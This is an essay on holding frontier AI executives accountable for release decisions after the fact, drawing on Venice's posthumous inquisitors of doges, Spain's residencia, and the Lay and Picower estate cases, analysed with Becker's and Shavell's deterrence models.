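# Judging leaders after the fact: the Venetian inquiry into dead doges and accountability for releasing frontier AI models

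## How a later penalty can influence a decision made now

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A release decision is a decision by their executives to make a model, or an update to one, available to users, or to publish its weights (the learned numbers that let anyone run a copy). A release can bring in money and prestige within weeks, but any harm may take years to appear, and much of it falls on people outside the company.

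Anyone who wants to prevent unsafe releases can check the model beforehand, or review the decision afterwards and penalise those who made it badly. The Republic of Venice took the second approach with its doges, the elected heads of state. From 1501, it appointed inquisitors after each doge died to find out whether he had kept his oath of office, and they could make his heirs pay. Whether a similar review could deter AI executives by putting their pay at stake depends first on how people weigh a gain today against a possible later penalty.

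### Approval beforehand and review afterwards

Suppose a homeowner wants to remove the wall between the kitchen and the living room. In one town, a council engineer must approve the drawings before work starts. In a neighbouring town, the builder can start without approval, but if the ceiling sags, a surveyor checks whether he put in a proper beam, and the builder pays if he did not. The surveyor's check is an after-the-fact review, meaning an examination of a decision once someone has carried it out.

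The engineer can stop a bad job, but has to go through every set of drawings, good ones included, and knows each house less well than the builder does. The surveyor sees how things turned out, by which time the ceiling is already down. His visit prevents damage only if the builder was thinking about him when choosing the beam. (A surveyor need not wait for a sagging ceiling, of course. He could inspect finished jobs at random, or all of them.)

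Work on AI governance has so far focused mainly on preventing harm. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that legal and policy scholars have given little attention to what should happen after harm, although some AI harms emerge only once people are using a system and no prior check could reliably anticipate them.

### The deterrence condition

Take an executive who cares only about her own finances and is choosing between releasing a model now and holding it back for more safety work. Let B be her private gain from releasing now, such as a bonus or a rise in the value of her shares. Let p be the chance that a reviewer later finds her at fault and makes her pay, S the size of the penalty, and d a discount for delay, because a dollar due in ten years weighs less than a dollar due today. The prospect of the penalty deters her when

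p × S × d > B

If the penalty is money, S can't exceed the wealth that can be collected. For someone with $50 million in collectible wealth, a $1 billion fine is equivalent to a $50 million fine.

A hypothetical example shows how demanding the condition is. Releasing now is worth $20 million to her. She sees a 30% chance of a penalty in ten years, and her reachable wealth is $50 million. At a discount rate of 5% a year, d is 1/1.05¹⁰, or 0.61. The expected penalty is then 0.3 × $50 million × 0.61, about $9.2 million. That is less than half her gain, so she releases. At those odds, only a penalty above about $109 million would change her mind, which is more than she could pay. A penalty of her whole $50 million would deter her only if p exceeded roughly 65%.

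The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Case | Expected penalty ($ million) | Penalty needed to deter ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 9.2 | 109 |
| The penalty comes at once | 15 | 67 |
| Reviewers also penalise one careful executive in ten | 6.1 | 163 |
| Her heirs pay, and she values their money at half her own | 4.6 | 217 |
| She believes the chance is 5% | 1.5 | 652 |

In this example, even an immediate penalty would not be enough, so delay is not the main problem. A reviewer could also cancel the discount by charging interest at the same 5% rate, provided the money is still there to collect.

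Mistakes by reviewers weaken an executive's incentive to be careful, because that incentive depends on how much caution lowers her risk of a penalty. If safety work cuts the risk from 30% to 10% rather than to zero, the reduction is only 20 percentage points instead of 30. She also acts on her own estimate of the risk, which may be too low. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists overconfidence among the distortions in the AI industry, which is young and full of venture-backed start-ups. An executive who is sure that her model is safe will also be sure that no reviewer will fault her for releasing it.

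Clawback is the recovery of pay that an executive has already received. If the company takes back only what the bad decision earned her, S equals B, and the condition holds only if p × d is greater than one, which it never is. Taking back the gain may be fair, but on this arithmetic it cannot alone deter a purely self-interested person. The same is true of malus, the cancellation of pay that a company has awarded but not yet paid out, though malus has the practical advantage that the executive cannot have spent the money.

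A penalty that falls due only after death, as in Venice, adds a factor k, the weight a person gives to money in her heirs' hands compared with money in her own. The condition becomes p × S × d × k > B. For someone with no heirs, or none she cares about, k is close to zero, and no posthumous fine will deter her, however large. The delay also becomes the rest of her life. If she expects to live another 40 years, d drops to 0.14, and with k at one half the expected penalty in the example is about $1 million. She also has those 40 years to spend the money or give it away. A posthumous penalty is more likely to deter someone who takes office in old age and has a family fortune to pass on.

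### Becker on certainty and severity

In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, the economist Gary Becker (1974) treated lawbreaking as an ordinary choice. A person commits an offence if its expected benefit exceeds what he could get by using his time and resources elsewhere. Becker modelled the offence as a gamble in which the offender is convicted with probability p and keeps his income minus the punishment, and otherwise keeps all of it. If offenders are indifferent to risk, only the product of probability and punishment matters, so halving the chance of conviction and doubling the punishment leaves the number of offences unchanged.

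Becker concluded from this that if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and punish those few extremely heavily, because police and courts cost money while a fine only moves it from one person to another. For executives, the ceiling on S limits this policy. Cutting p from 30% to 3% in the example above would raise the required penalty to more than $1 billion.

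Becker's analysis also implies that if offenders enjoy risk, raising the probability of punishment deters them more than raising its severity by the same percentage. He read the data on serious crime in the United States as showing this pattern. No such data exist for people who run AI companies, but start-up founders probably like risk at least as much as most people do, so a likely review should deter them more than a harsher but unlikely one. Becker also noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very harsh, so raising the punishment (S) can lower the probability of conviction (p).

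Becker's framework offers one way past the limit that an executive's wealth puts on fines. He converted every punishment, including prison, into its money equivalent for the offender. By that measure, a prison term or a ban from the industry can exceed everything an executive owns. Unlike a fine, these punishments also burden everyone else, who must pay for guards and buildings or go without her work.

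### Shavell on when liability fails

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, asked a similar question about accidents, where the person who causes the harm did not set out to do so. That is closer to the case of an unsafe AI release. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) he supposed that a party chooses how much to spend on care, x, so as to minimise

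x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here p(x) is the chance of an accident, which falls as care rises; q is the chance that someone sues; h is the harm; and y is the party's assets. (The single p in the deterrence condition above combines the chances of an accident and a suit.) Liability gives the right incentive only when q is 1 and y is at least h. In practice, Shavell observed, victims may never sue, either because they cannot trace the harm to its source or because the harm is spread thinly over many people.

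Both problems are plausible for AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says it is uncertain whether existing liability law can handle general-purpose AI, partly because harms are hard to trace to particular design choices and partly because model developers, application builders, deployers and users share responsibility. In the model in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), companies spend on checking their AI systems in proportion to the liability they actually face, and that spending falls to the feasible minimum as liability approaches zero. This result is theoretical, but it follows the same logic as Shavell's.

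A party is judgment-proof if it owes more than the assets that others can reach. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gave the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm, and who will treat the $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000. Such people take too little care and take up risky activities they should avoid. For example, an electric utility with assets of $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because the utility can lose only its $100 million.

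How serious this problem is depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, a party pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less than due care. Shavell showed that negligence still induces adequate care at some levels of wealth too low for strict liability to do so. His example of a person with $30,000 can illustrate why, with some invented odds. Suppose a $2,000 precaution would cut the chance of the accident from 10% to 5%. It is well worth taking because it prevents $5,000 in expected harm. Under strict liability, it saves him only 5% of $30,000, or $1,500, so he skips it. Under negligence, the precaution frees him from liability altogether, which is worth 10% of $30,000, or $3,000, so he takes it.

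A review that clears executives who took proper care can influence them even though they could never pay for a disaster measured in billions. (Elon Musk, whose fortune Trout puts at around $374 billion, is an exception.) However, Shavell (2008) explains in *Liability for Accidents* that a negligence rule governs how carefully people do something, not how much of it they do, and he names research and development as one of the activities that such a standard may miss. A reviewer who asks only whether the executive ran the required tests will not consider whether the company should have been building that model at all.

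Where wrongdoers often escape liability, the textbook remedy is to multiply the damages. Shavell notes that if the chance of liability is q, damages of h/q for a harm of h restore the full incentive. At 30%, that means more than three times the harm, which doesn't help against someone who cannot pay for the harm even once. For such judgment-proof parties, Shavell considers other remedies: compulsory insurance, a minimum level of assets, extending liability to others who can control the party's conduct, direct safety regulation, and criminal penalties. If the insurer cannot see how careful the policyholder is, however, insurance can weaken the incentive to take care instead of strengthening it. Indemnification, a company's promise to pay its executives' legal costs and liabilities, creates the same danger because it can reduce an executive's own S to zero.

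*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983) lists four considerations for choosing between later penalties and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the parties could pay, whether they would face a suit, and what each system costs to run. A regulator who cannot see each party's circumstances has to set one standard for all, which will be too strict for some and too lax for others. That favours liability where the developer understands its model better than any official does. In the formal model, the two usually work best together, and the required standard can then be somewhat lower than under regulation alone. But if the chance of a suit or the party's ability to pay is very small, liability adds nothing to regulation. A later review of executives is likewise worth adding to prior approval only if they are likely enough to face a penalty and able to pay enough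 of it.

It is disputed how judgment-proof AI companies are. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, asked whether they could meet a liability of $20 billion. Using mid-2025 figures, which are now badly out of date for the fast-growing start-ups, he thought it very implausible that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon would be unable to pay, but entirely plausible that many start-ups would be. He also doubts the judgment-proof model itself, because it counts only the money a party has today and leaves out future profits and everything other than money. He asks whether Sam Altman of OpenAI or Musk of xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash against a major accident. His gut answer is no, because both men are in a race that they believe will shape the future of humanity. In the deterrence condition, this makes B far larger than any bonus. His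 objection seems right for some founders, but it applies less to the many managers below them who are also involved in a release.

A penalty that waits for harm cannot work when the harm is so severe that nobody would be left to pay. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build artificial general intelligence in which a disaster would ruin both the leader and the follower. Because both would be ruined no matter who released first, the risk gives neither a reason to hold back. A liability that falls only on the leader does give the leader a reason, but not if the catastrophe itself is the trigger. The paper therefore sets the trigger earlier, for example at deployment without independent safety certification, and has the developer post the money in advance.

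### Six questions for every case

*The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (Shavell, 1993) sorts methods of enforcement by the type of sanction, when someone intervenes, and who intervenes. Six somewhat more specific questions let us compare a Venetian doge with a bank manager or the head of an AI company.

1. What standard did the reviewers apply? A written one, such as an oath or a safety framework (a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what must be in place before release), makes fault easier to establish and mistaken penalties rarer.
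2. Who reviewed the decision? Reviewers who depend on the executive's goodwill, or who cannot get at the records, lower p.
3. What triggered the review? It may follow every term of office automatically, or wait for a disaster or a lawsuit that might never come.
4. Whose money was at stake? The decision-maker, the heirs, the company and its insurer are very different payers, and only some of them were in the room.
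5. How long after the decision did the penalty arrive? Time shrinks d and scatters assets, though it also brings harms to light.
6. What was the penalty? It may be the return of a bonus, a fine on top, a ban or prison, and the answer settles how large S can get.

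## Venice: the oath, the inquisitors and the heirs who paid

Venice was a republic run by noble families. Its doge served for life but shared almost every decision with councils of other noblemen. The largest was the Great Council, the assembly of adult male nobles. The doge's oath of office, the promissione ducale, was a written list of the limits on his powers.

### The limits on a living doge

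Da Mosto's guide to the Venetian state archive (1937) lists the main restrictions on the doge in its entry on the office, *Doge*. A doge could not send state letters without his councillors' permission, or open incoming ones unless they were present. He had to agree his answers to ambassadors with them first, and could not see ambassadors privately in his rooms. He needed permission to leave the city or to resign, though others could force him to resign. He could not own estates abroad, accept gifts, or order building work in St Mark's Square or its church. He could display his family's coat of arms in only one room of the palace.

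The rules also restricted the doge's relatives, mainly to stop the office from becoming hereditary. They could not take gifts or church benefices (posts that came with an income). From 1473 his sons and grandsons could not sit on any council except the Great Council, and in 1476 they also lost the right to sit on the boards that prepared government business. The Republic did not let a doge's brother and two of his sons sit in the Senate until 1763, and even then they could not vote while he lived.

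The oldest surviving oath of this kind, which Enrico Dandolo swore in 1193, already banned direct correspondence with foreign princes. In 1229 the Venetians set up a commission of five correctors to revise the text between one doge's death and the next one's election, and later correctors kept adding to it. Marino Grimani's oath of 1595 ran to 108 pages, and that of Ludovico Manin, the last doge, ran to 301 pages in 1789. Many of the rules were specific enough for an outsider to check, such as the rule that councillors be in the room when the doge opened a letter. But 301 pages of promises are hard to keep, so by the end a determined inquisitor could probably have found a broken promise by almost any doge.

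The oath left the doge more influence than this list might suggest. He presided over all the councils and could propose any law in any of them without consulting anyone. When he spoke for his own proposal, he stood and took off his ducal cap, and every nobleman present had to stand too. As Da Mosto noted, a doge of unusual ability could therefore influence affairs of state considerably. He could argue for a disastrous war in the proper council without breaking his oath.

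Venice also controlled who became doge. From 1268, the electors were chosen by alternating rounds of lottery and voting. A lottery cut thirty men to nine, the nine chose forty, another lottery cut the forty to twelve, and further rounds produced groups of 25, nine, 45 and eleven. The eleven named the 41 men who elected the doge. Later rules required a candidate to win at least 25 of the 41 votes and barred candidates' relatives from the 41. In 1676 the Great Council refused to confirm Giovanni Sagredo as doge because of fraud in his election. The inquisitors added to these heavy controls on who took office and to those on what he did there, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the other controls.

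### Calling a doge to account while he was alive

Venice sometimes acted against sitting doges before it had inquisitors. Marin Falier plotted to overthrow the restrictions on his office, and the Venetians executed him in 1355. Lorenzo Celsi, doge in the 1360s, faced an inquiry merely for having a kind of small sceptre carried at ceremonies. According to Da Mosto, the inquiry came to nothing, but it upset Celsi so much that it hastened his death. If the story is true, an investigation could badly hurt a doge even without a penalty, but only while he was alive.

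The removal of Francesco Foscari in 1457 was much more disruptive. The historian Dennis Romano describes it in an essay in *Venice and the Veneto during the Renaissance* (2014), edited by Knapton, Law and Smith. The Council of Ten, a small, powerful body responsible for state security, had repeatedly tried the doge's son Jacopo. The Ten feared that the Foscari would take revenge through the courts, so they barred Jacopo's relatives from judging any of them, and soon extended this protection to their own sons, brothers and grandsons. They imposed the same kind of ban in two cases of electoral fraud, and by June 1457 these bans had disqualified so many noblemen that the Ten worried about reaching a quorum for elections.

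Jacopo died in exile early that year, and his elderly father more or less stopped working. On 22 October the Ten voted to remove him. Foscari replied that only the Great Council, which had elected him, could do that. The Ten narrowly decided, on the fourth ballot, that it had the authority. Jacopo Loredan, one of its three heads, came from a family that was already a rival of the Foscari, and he argued for the Ten's right to act. Foscari died a week after he left office. The nobility split between his supporters and opponents, and many ordinary members of the Great Council thought the Ten had gone too far.

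In October 1458, the Ten barred itself from dealing with the ducal oath except in cases of conspiracy. By 34 votes to 2, it also stopped taking offices or judicial rights away from the relatives of people it convicted, because nobody should bear the blame for another person's fault. It kept exceptions for treason and for cases where it judged both the convicted man and his sons dangerous.

An inquiry after death avoids some of this trouble. Nobody has to decide whether to remove the head of state or who has the right to do so, and the accused cannot use his position to obstruct the investigation. His relatives still can, and in Venice they sat on the same councils as the other nobles. The nobles who created the inquisitors would have known Foscari's story, though it is only a guess that they were thinking of him.

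### From the deathbed to the bill

History Walks Venice's *However, we’ll make another* describes what happened after a doge's death in the late Republic. His master of ceremonies informed the Collegio, the executive body of the doge's six councillors and sixteen ministers. He also handed over the doge's seal and the keys of the treasury. The senior member expressed regret and added, "however, we will make another." The family took the body back the same day for a private burial. An effigy in ducal robes lay in state in the palace for the next three days.

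The wax-faced effigy dates from 1485, when Doge Giovanni Mocenigo died of plague and the Venetians did not want his corpse on display. It also separated the man from the office. The state gave the office a funeral and treated the dead man as a private citizen, whose family could be made to answer for what he had done.

While the effigy lay in state, the Venetians elected two temporary magistracies. The inquisitors of the deceased doge went through all his papers, and if they found irregularities, his family had to pay. The correctors compared his conduct with his oath, looked for weaknesses in the oath itself and sent the Great Council suggestions for changing it. The correctors had to finish by the next election, but the inquisitors could work for years.

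The correctors' deadline could be very tight. Agostino Barbarigo died on 20 September 1501, and the election of his successor opened on 27 September, which left a week at most. Anything the inquisitors discovered after that came too late for the new doge's oath and would have had to wait almost twenty years for the next vacancy.

The inquisitors did have many records to examine. *Cancelleria inferiore. Doge* (Bonfiglio and Rossi, 1979), an inventory of one part of the doges' archive, lists 265 items, including registers of letters from the reigns of Barbarigo and his successors. But records could go astray. According to the inventory, one register of letters from the reign of Girolamo Priuli, doge from 1559 to 1567, was found in the house of Antonio Marsilio, a chancellor. A missing register can hide a breach of the oath, or leave a doge's family unable to show that the councillors had approved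 a letter.

Neither Da Mosto nor History Walks Venice explains which body elected the inquisitors, who passed sentence or whether the family could appeal. The heirs of Leonardo Loredan had a lawyer, so there must have been some kind of hearing. The Ten's rule of 1458 would have kept the Ten out of such cases, if the rule was still in force. History Walks Venice gives no time limit and says only that the inquisitors could work for years, which suggests that families might live with an unsettled claim for a long time.

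### When the office began

Da Mosto dated the inquisitors to 1501, while other accounts place their creation after Foscari's death in 1457. 1501 seems more likely, because Da Mosto ran the archive that holds the Republic's papers, and the earliest posthumous inquiry he mentioned concerned Barbarigo, who died that year. Romano described three reforms that the Ten passed in October 1458, and none of them created such an office. One removed the ducal oath from the Ten's business, which left open who should enforce it. This may be how Foscari's name came to be linked to the inquisitors, or there may have been a one-off inquiry after his death that later writers mistook for the start of a permanent institution.

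If Da Mosto was right about the date, Barbarigo ruled for fifteen years without any reason to expect inquisitors, so they could not have deterred him. Leonardo Loredan, who succeeded him in October 1501, was the first doge to take office knowing that someone would go through his papers after his death.

### Agostino Barbarigo

Barbarigo became doge in 1486, directly after his brother Marco, which was awkward for a republic that had spent centuries trying to keep the office from becoming hereditary. Da Mosto recorded that the inquiry after Barbarigo's death concerned "abuses" but gave no charges, defence or sum. Barbarigo was reputed to accept gifts and trade in favours. Both would count as abuses, and the ban on gifts was one of the plainest rules in the oath.

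The oath Barbarigo had to obey still exists. Bonfiglio and Rossi listed a parchment volume in its original binding, dated 1485 to 1501, that contains the articles of the oath for both Barbarigo brothers. Historians can therefore see the standard that applied to him, but the outcome of his case is obscure. The evidence here does not support citing his family as one that paid a particular penalty.

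### Leonardo Loredan

Loredan's case is better documented. He became doge at 64, with 27 of the 41 votes. He had started out at 19 as a lawyer in a court that dealt largely with financial scandals and bankruptcies, and had since held many of the Republic's senior posts.

Venice was at war for most of Loredan's reign. In 1503 he made peace with the Ottomans, giving up territory and agreeing to pay an annual tribute. In 1509, an alliance of the pope, the emperor and the kings of France and Aragon attacked Venice, whose army lost the battle of Agnadello. Within weeks Venice lost most of its mainland possessions, including Padua. Loredan called for sacrifice and general mobilisation, the Venetians retook Padua, and by early 1517 they had recovered most of what they had lost.

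The conduct that got Loredan's family into trouble seems to date mainly from the peace that followed. Financial scandals were common in those years, and men bought public offices at inflated prices. Loredan, by then in his eighties, used his influence to obtain titles and offices for his children and other relatives. In June 1521 he developed gangrene in one leg. While he was dying, his children moved furniture and other objects from his apartment in the palace to their own house, and they kept his death on 22 June secret for several hours. They may only have been collecting family property, but the episode shows how easily heirs could remove money or papers before any inquisitor arrived.

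The inquisitors investigated, and the heirs hired Carlo Contarini, one of the best lawyers in Venice. They lost, and reportedly had to pay 9,500 ducats. The usual account doesn't include Contarini's arguments or a breakdown of the sum.

The fine of 9,500 ducats was equal to 38 years of the 250-ducat annuity that Loredan's father had left his younger son. It was a lighter burden for a rich noble family. The diarist Malipiero put the fortune of Andrea Vendramin, who became doge in 1476, at about 160,000 ducats, so the fine would have taken about 6% of it. Loredan's own wealth may have been quite different, but the penalty did not ruin the family. In about 1572 a large monument to him went up beside the high altar of Santi Giovanni e Paolo, with a statue of the doge rising to defend Venice against its enemies.

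### Venality, policy or politics?

The reported grounds for fining Loredan's heirs were his commercial conduct and his favours to his family. The evidence suggests that the inquisitors did not fine them for the defeat at Agnadello. The inquisitors enforced the doge's oath, and losing a battle did not break it. The councils also shared responsibility for the war, the defeat was twelve years old when Loredan died, and Venice had since regained most of the territory. This matters for modern uses of the example because a fine for losing a battle would have been a precedent for penalising bad judgement.

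That does not rule out a political motive. Rival families had helped stir up some of the scandals of his last years and may have been partly responsible for the trial. The title of Bernard Doumerc's 2004 article in Studi Veneziani includes a line in Venetian calling Loredan a tyrant and a question about whether this was the end of Venetian republicanism. Someone who saw him as a tyrant had reasons to pursue his estate that had little to do with the price of an office.

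If many nobles were buying offices, a case against only one family looks selective. But the doge's relatives were under stricter rules than other nobles, so a doge could commit a breach by buying his son an office that another noble could acceptably buy for his. The charges could be well founded even if they came from the family's enemies. An inquiry that runs automatically after every doge's death gives some protection against selective prosecution, because nobody has to decide to open it. But it can't control how hard the inquisitors look or what they choose to overlook.

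The penalty is probably better described as a fine, or perhaps a debt of the estate, than as a forfeiture. Forfeiture usually means that the state takes property connected with an offence, or everything an offender owns, whereas Loredan's heirs had to pay a fixed sum and kept the rest. Nor was it a clawback in the modern sense, since nobody is known to have calculated the amount from his pay. If the 9,500 ducats only matched what the family had gained, the heirs ended up roughly where they would have been had he kept his oath. If the sum was higher, they were worse off, but the surviving figure alone is not enough to tell which happened.

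Making heirs pay seems to conflict with the Ten's 1458 principle that nobody should be blamed for someone else's fault. (Modern law also limits how far a state can penalise heirs.) One answer is that the money came from the doge's estate, so his children lost only part of an inheritance. Another is that the children in this case had themselves received the offices. The case for making heirs pay is weaker when an heir received nothing while the doge lived, and weaker still if inquisitors could demand more than the estate contained, which is unclear.

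### Did it keep doges honest?

Loredan took office as the inquisitors were starting work on his predecessor. This gave him a clear warning, but his heirs were still fined. He also seems to have committed his worst breaches in extreme old age, when the inquiry into his own conduct was closest.

The deterrence condition for a posthumous penalty, p × S × d × k > B, helps to explain this. The factor k, the weight he gives to his heirs' money, usually weakens such a penalty. But when a doge breaks his oath to enrich his children, the gain goes to the heirs as well. If the family gains G, he values that gain at k × G, and the fine deters him when

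p × S × d × k > k × G

The k cancels, leaving p × S × d > G. A doge who cares half as much about his children's money as about his own therefore makes the same choice as one who cares about both equally. A doge who does not care about his children's money at all has no reason to break the rules for them. Posthumous fines are therefore better suited to nepotism than to offences a doge commits for his own comfort or glory.

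Delay was not much of an obstacle either. The 45 doges from Loredan to Paolo Renier, who died in 1789, served a little over six years on average. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a fine due in six years counts about 75% as much as one due today.

The remaining factors are the probability and size of the penalty. Suppose that Loredan, four years before his death, thought there was an even chance that his heirs would have to pay 9,500 ducats. Discounted at 5%, the expected penalty was about 3,900 ducats. Several offices for several relatives, with the income and standing they brought for decades, could easily be worth more. The odds are invented, but the example shows that a penalty can be too small even when it is well timed and falls on the right people.

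The prospect of an inquiry after his death evidently did not make Giovanni Corner, who became doge in 1625, refuse favours for his family. By then the inquisitors had existed for more than a century. Da Mosto reported that Corner violated his oath to benefit his sons and his brother-in-law, and that Renier Zeno, a head of the Council of Ten, publicly rebuked him for it in 1625. In 1626 the pope made one of the sons, Federico, a cardinal, although a doge's relatives were not supposed to accept church benefices.

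Zeno made his challenge while something could still be done about the breaches, whereas a posthumous inquiry comes too late. It was also dangerous. In December 1627, another of the doge's sons, Giorgio, and a group of accomplices attacked Zeno and left him badly wounded. The Ten banished Giorgio. Inquisitors who wait until the doge is dead are probably safer, because his family has lost its most powerful member.

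The two doges who broke the rules show that the threat to a doge's heirs did not reliably deter misconduct, even the kind it was best designed to prevent. But two cases do not prove that the inquisitors failed. Forty-six doges died between 1501 and the end of the Republic in 1797, and the archive would hold no trace of a doge who turned down a gift because he was thinking of his heirs. Nor can a clean record be credited to the inquisitors, since the councillors were reading the doge's letters all along. A fair test would compare doges before and after 1501, but the oath became stricter over the same period, so the comparison would mix the two effects.

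### Spain's residencia

The Spanish monarchy reviewed its officials while they were still alive. In Castile, and later in Spain's American colonies, a governor or magistrate had to undergo a residencia at the end of his term, so called because he had to remain in the place he had governed until the review was over. A judge appointed by the Crown questioned witnesses in secret, examined the official's records and invited the public to bring complaints. The official could answer the charges and appeal against the verdict, in colonial cases to the Council of the Indies in Spain. Penalties included fines, compensation and bans from further office.

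Like the Venetian inquiry, the residencia was routine, so it did not depend on a scandal. But unlike a dead doge, the official faced the penalty himself, usually within a few years of the decisions in question, and a ban could end his career.

The official also had to provide a bond when he took up his post, with guarantors who would pay if he did not. This set money aside before he could spend or hide it, and gave the guarantors a reason to care how he behaved. If Loredan's family had posted a bond in 1501, what his children took from the palace twenty years later would have mattered less.

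The choice of judge was a weak point. The Crown often gave the job to the official's successor, who knew the post and was travelling there anyway. The successor might be harsh to discredit a rival, or lenient because his own successor would be judging him in a few years.

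## Dead executives' estates: Kenneth Lay and Jeffry Picower

American courts can also take money from a dead person's estate, but generally only to recover or compensate, not to punish. The difference decided two large fraud cases. The criminal case against Kenneth Lay, founder of the energy company Enron, collapsed when he died, although a jury had already convicted him. The estate of Jeffry Picower, an investor with the fraudster Bernard Madoff, gave up $7.2 billion although no court had found him guilty of anything. (Picower was not one of Madoff's executives, but the same rules would apply to an executive's estate.)

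### How Lay's conviction disappeared

Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, after revelations of widespread accounting fraud. The collapse wiped out more than 5,000 jobs and $1 billion in employees' retirement funds, according to a news report reposted by Nation of Law (2011). On 25 May 2006, after a sixteen-week trial, a jury convicted Lay of conspiracy, wire fraud and securities fraud. Judge Sim Lake, who tried four more charges without a jury, found him guilty of bank fraud and of lying to banks. Lay died of a heart attack on 5 July, before Lake could sentence him.

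Lay's estate asked Lake to cancel the conviction, and he did so that October. His order in *United States of America v. Kenneth L. Lay*, issued in the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, rests on a doctrine called abatement. If a defendant dies before a court has decided his first appeal, the whole prosecution lapses, and legally he was never convicted or even charged. The rule covered Lay even though he had not yet had the chance to file an appeal.

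Lake took two reasons for the doctrine from a 2004 decision of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose rulings bound him. The first, finality, is that trials can go wrong, so the state should not permanently label a person guilty if he died before his appeal was decided. The second is that criminal courts exist mainly to punish, and they cannot punish the dead. This second reason is more convincing for prison than for financial penalties, since a fine can still be collected from an estate. But the heirs, who have not been convicted, would then bear the fine.

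Until 2004, the Fifth Circuit made an exception for orders that compensated victims. It dropped the exception because an order that depends on a conviction cannot outlast it. Lake therefore refused a request for restitution from Russell Butler, who said he was a victim of Lay's crimes. Prosecutors did not dispute the precedent, but they argued that the estate should not keep the proceeds of fraud and asked Lake to wait until the planned sentencing date so that Congress could change the law. He replied that he had to follow the law as it stood. JURIST (2006), a legal news service, reported that the Justice Department planned an appeal but dropped it after Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill to modify the doctrine.

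Federal courts still apply abatement. Chief Judge Barron (2024) noted that the First Circuit had routinely applied it in unpublished rulings but never in a precedential one. The US Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit (2024) held that restitution and forfeiture orders abate along with the conviction.

The doctrine favours defendants who contest their charges over those who plead guilty. Patterson Belknap's *Second Circuit Finds Death Extinguishes Trial Convictions and Related Restitution Order* describes a 2017 case in which a man died with his appeal pending. The court vacated his trial convictions and the related restitution. It let his tax convictions stand because he had pleaded guilty to those charges and waived his right to appeal.

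### What the government could still claim

On 23 October 2006, the day Lake had set for the sentencing, the Justice Department sued for $12.7 million of Lay's assets, according to JURIST's *US brings civil suit against Lay estate seeking $12.7 million in assets* (2006). This was a civil forfeiture claim. *Negative Energy Haunts the House of Ken Lay*, by the estate lawyer Brooks, explains that criminal forfeiture is a punishment and requires a conviction, whereas civil forfeiture is a claim against the property itself. The government must connect the property to a crime, but it need not have convicted or even charged the owner.

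An FBI agent estimated that Lay had made about $99 million from the fraud. He could trace only $12.7 million of it to specific assets: about $10.2 million in a family investment partnership, $2.5 million in mortgage payments on a Houston apartment and $22,680 in a bank account. The remaining $86.3 million had been dispersed. Even if the government had won completely, it would have taken only 13% of what it believed Lay had gained.

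The criminal case might have brought in much more. The government had been trying to seize over $40 million, according to Democracy Now!'s *Vacated Conviction for Late Enron Founder Kenneth Lay* (2006). Part of the gap may come from a difference in procedure. In a criminal case, the government can sometimes take substitute assets when the tainted property is no longer available, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Crime and Forfeiture* (2023). If a defendant has spent the stolen money, for example, the government can take clean money instead. In the civil case against Lay's estate, it had to find the tainted money itself.

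Lay's death also took away the government's best evidence against him, his criminal conviction. The Securities and Exchange Commission's *Court Grants Summary Judgment To Conclude Civil Case Against Former Enron CEO* (2015) announced that the US financial markets regulator had won its civil case against Jeffrey Skilling, Enron's former chief executive, who was still alive. It won without a trial because Skilling's criminal conviction stopped him from disputing the same facts again. An abated conviction has no such effect, so the government would have to prove Lay's fraud afresh, though to the lower standard of a civil court.

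Lay's widow, Linda, contested the claim. She argued, for example, that the government could not take a $6 million apartment based on $2.5 million in mortgage payments. A judge allowed the case to proceed in 2007, as the ABA Journal's *Government May Seek Assets From Estate of Dead Enron Founder* reported, and it was still ongoing in September 2011. The US Department of Justice's *United States v. Kenneth L. Lay* (2006), a case page last updated in 2023, lists the case as pending, though the page may be out of date. It is unclear how much the estate finally gave up.

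A settlement also gave Enron's pension plans a $12 million claim on Lay's estate, but the US Department of Labor warned that the amount recovered would depend on what assets were left (*U.S. Department of Labor Announces $12 Million Settlement*, 2006). The tax authorities pursued the estate and Linda Lay for $3.9 million and lost in court, according to the blog Don't Mess With Taxes.

### Why the claim on Picower's estate survived

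Madoff's investment business was a Ponzi scheme that paid earlier investors with later investors' money. Clients lost about $20 billion. The US Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York reported in *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Agreement to Recover $7.2 Billion for Victims* (2010) that Picower had invested with Madoff since at least the late 1970s and had taken out $7,206,157,717 more than he put in.

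The trustee recovering money for Madoff's customers sued Picower in the spring of 2009, alleging that he might have known, or should have known, of the fraud. Picower died that October, aged 67. His death ended any criminal case, according to The Daily Beast's *$7.2 Billion Picower Settlement* (2010), but the civil litigation continued. In December 2010, his widow agreed that the estate would return the full $7.2 billion. About $5 billion settled the trustee's claims, and the other $2.2 billion was a civil forfeiture to the government, which also intended it for victims.

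The claim survived Picower's death because it did not depend on his guilt. Madoff had no real profits to pay out, so anyone who withdrew more than they had invested was holding other customers' money. The same applied to Picower's estate. The settlement contained no finding or admission of fault, and the estate maintained that Picower had known nothing of the fraud.

Picower's family also had reasons to settle. He had left most of his fortune to a new charitable foundation, which could hardly begin work while billions of dollars were in dispute. The court order approving the settlement barred certain kinds of further lawsuits against the estate, according to *SRZ Settles Picower Case for $7.2 Billion*, published by Schulte Roth & Zabel, the law firm that negotiated the settlement.

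The payment was large but not much of a deterrent, because Picower himself never had to pay it and it equaled his net withdrawals to the dollar. It included no interest, so his estate kept whatever the money had earned in the meantime.

### Civil penalties and civil repayment

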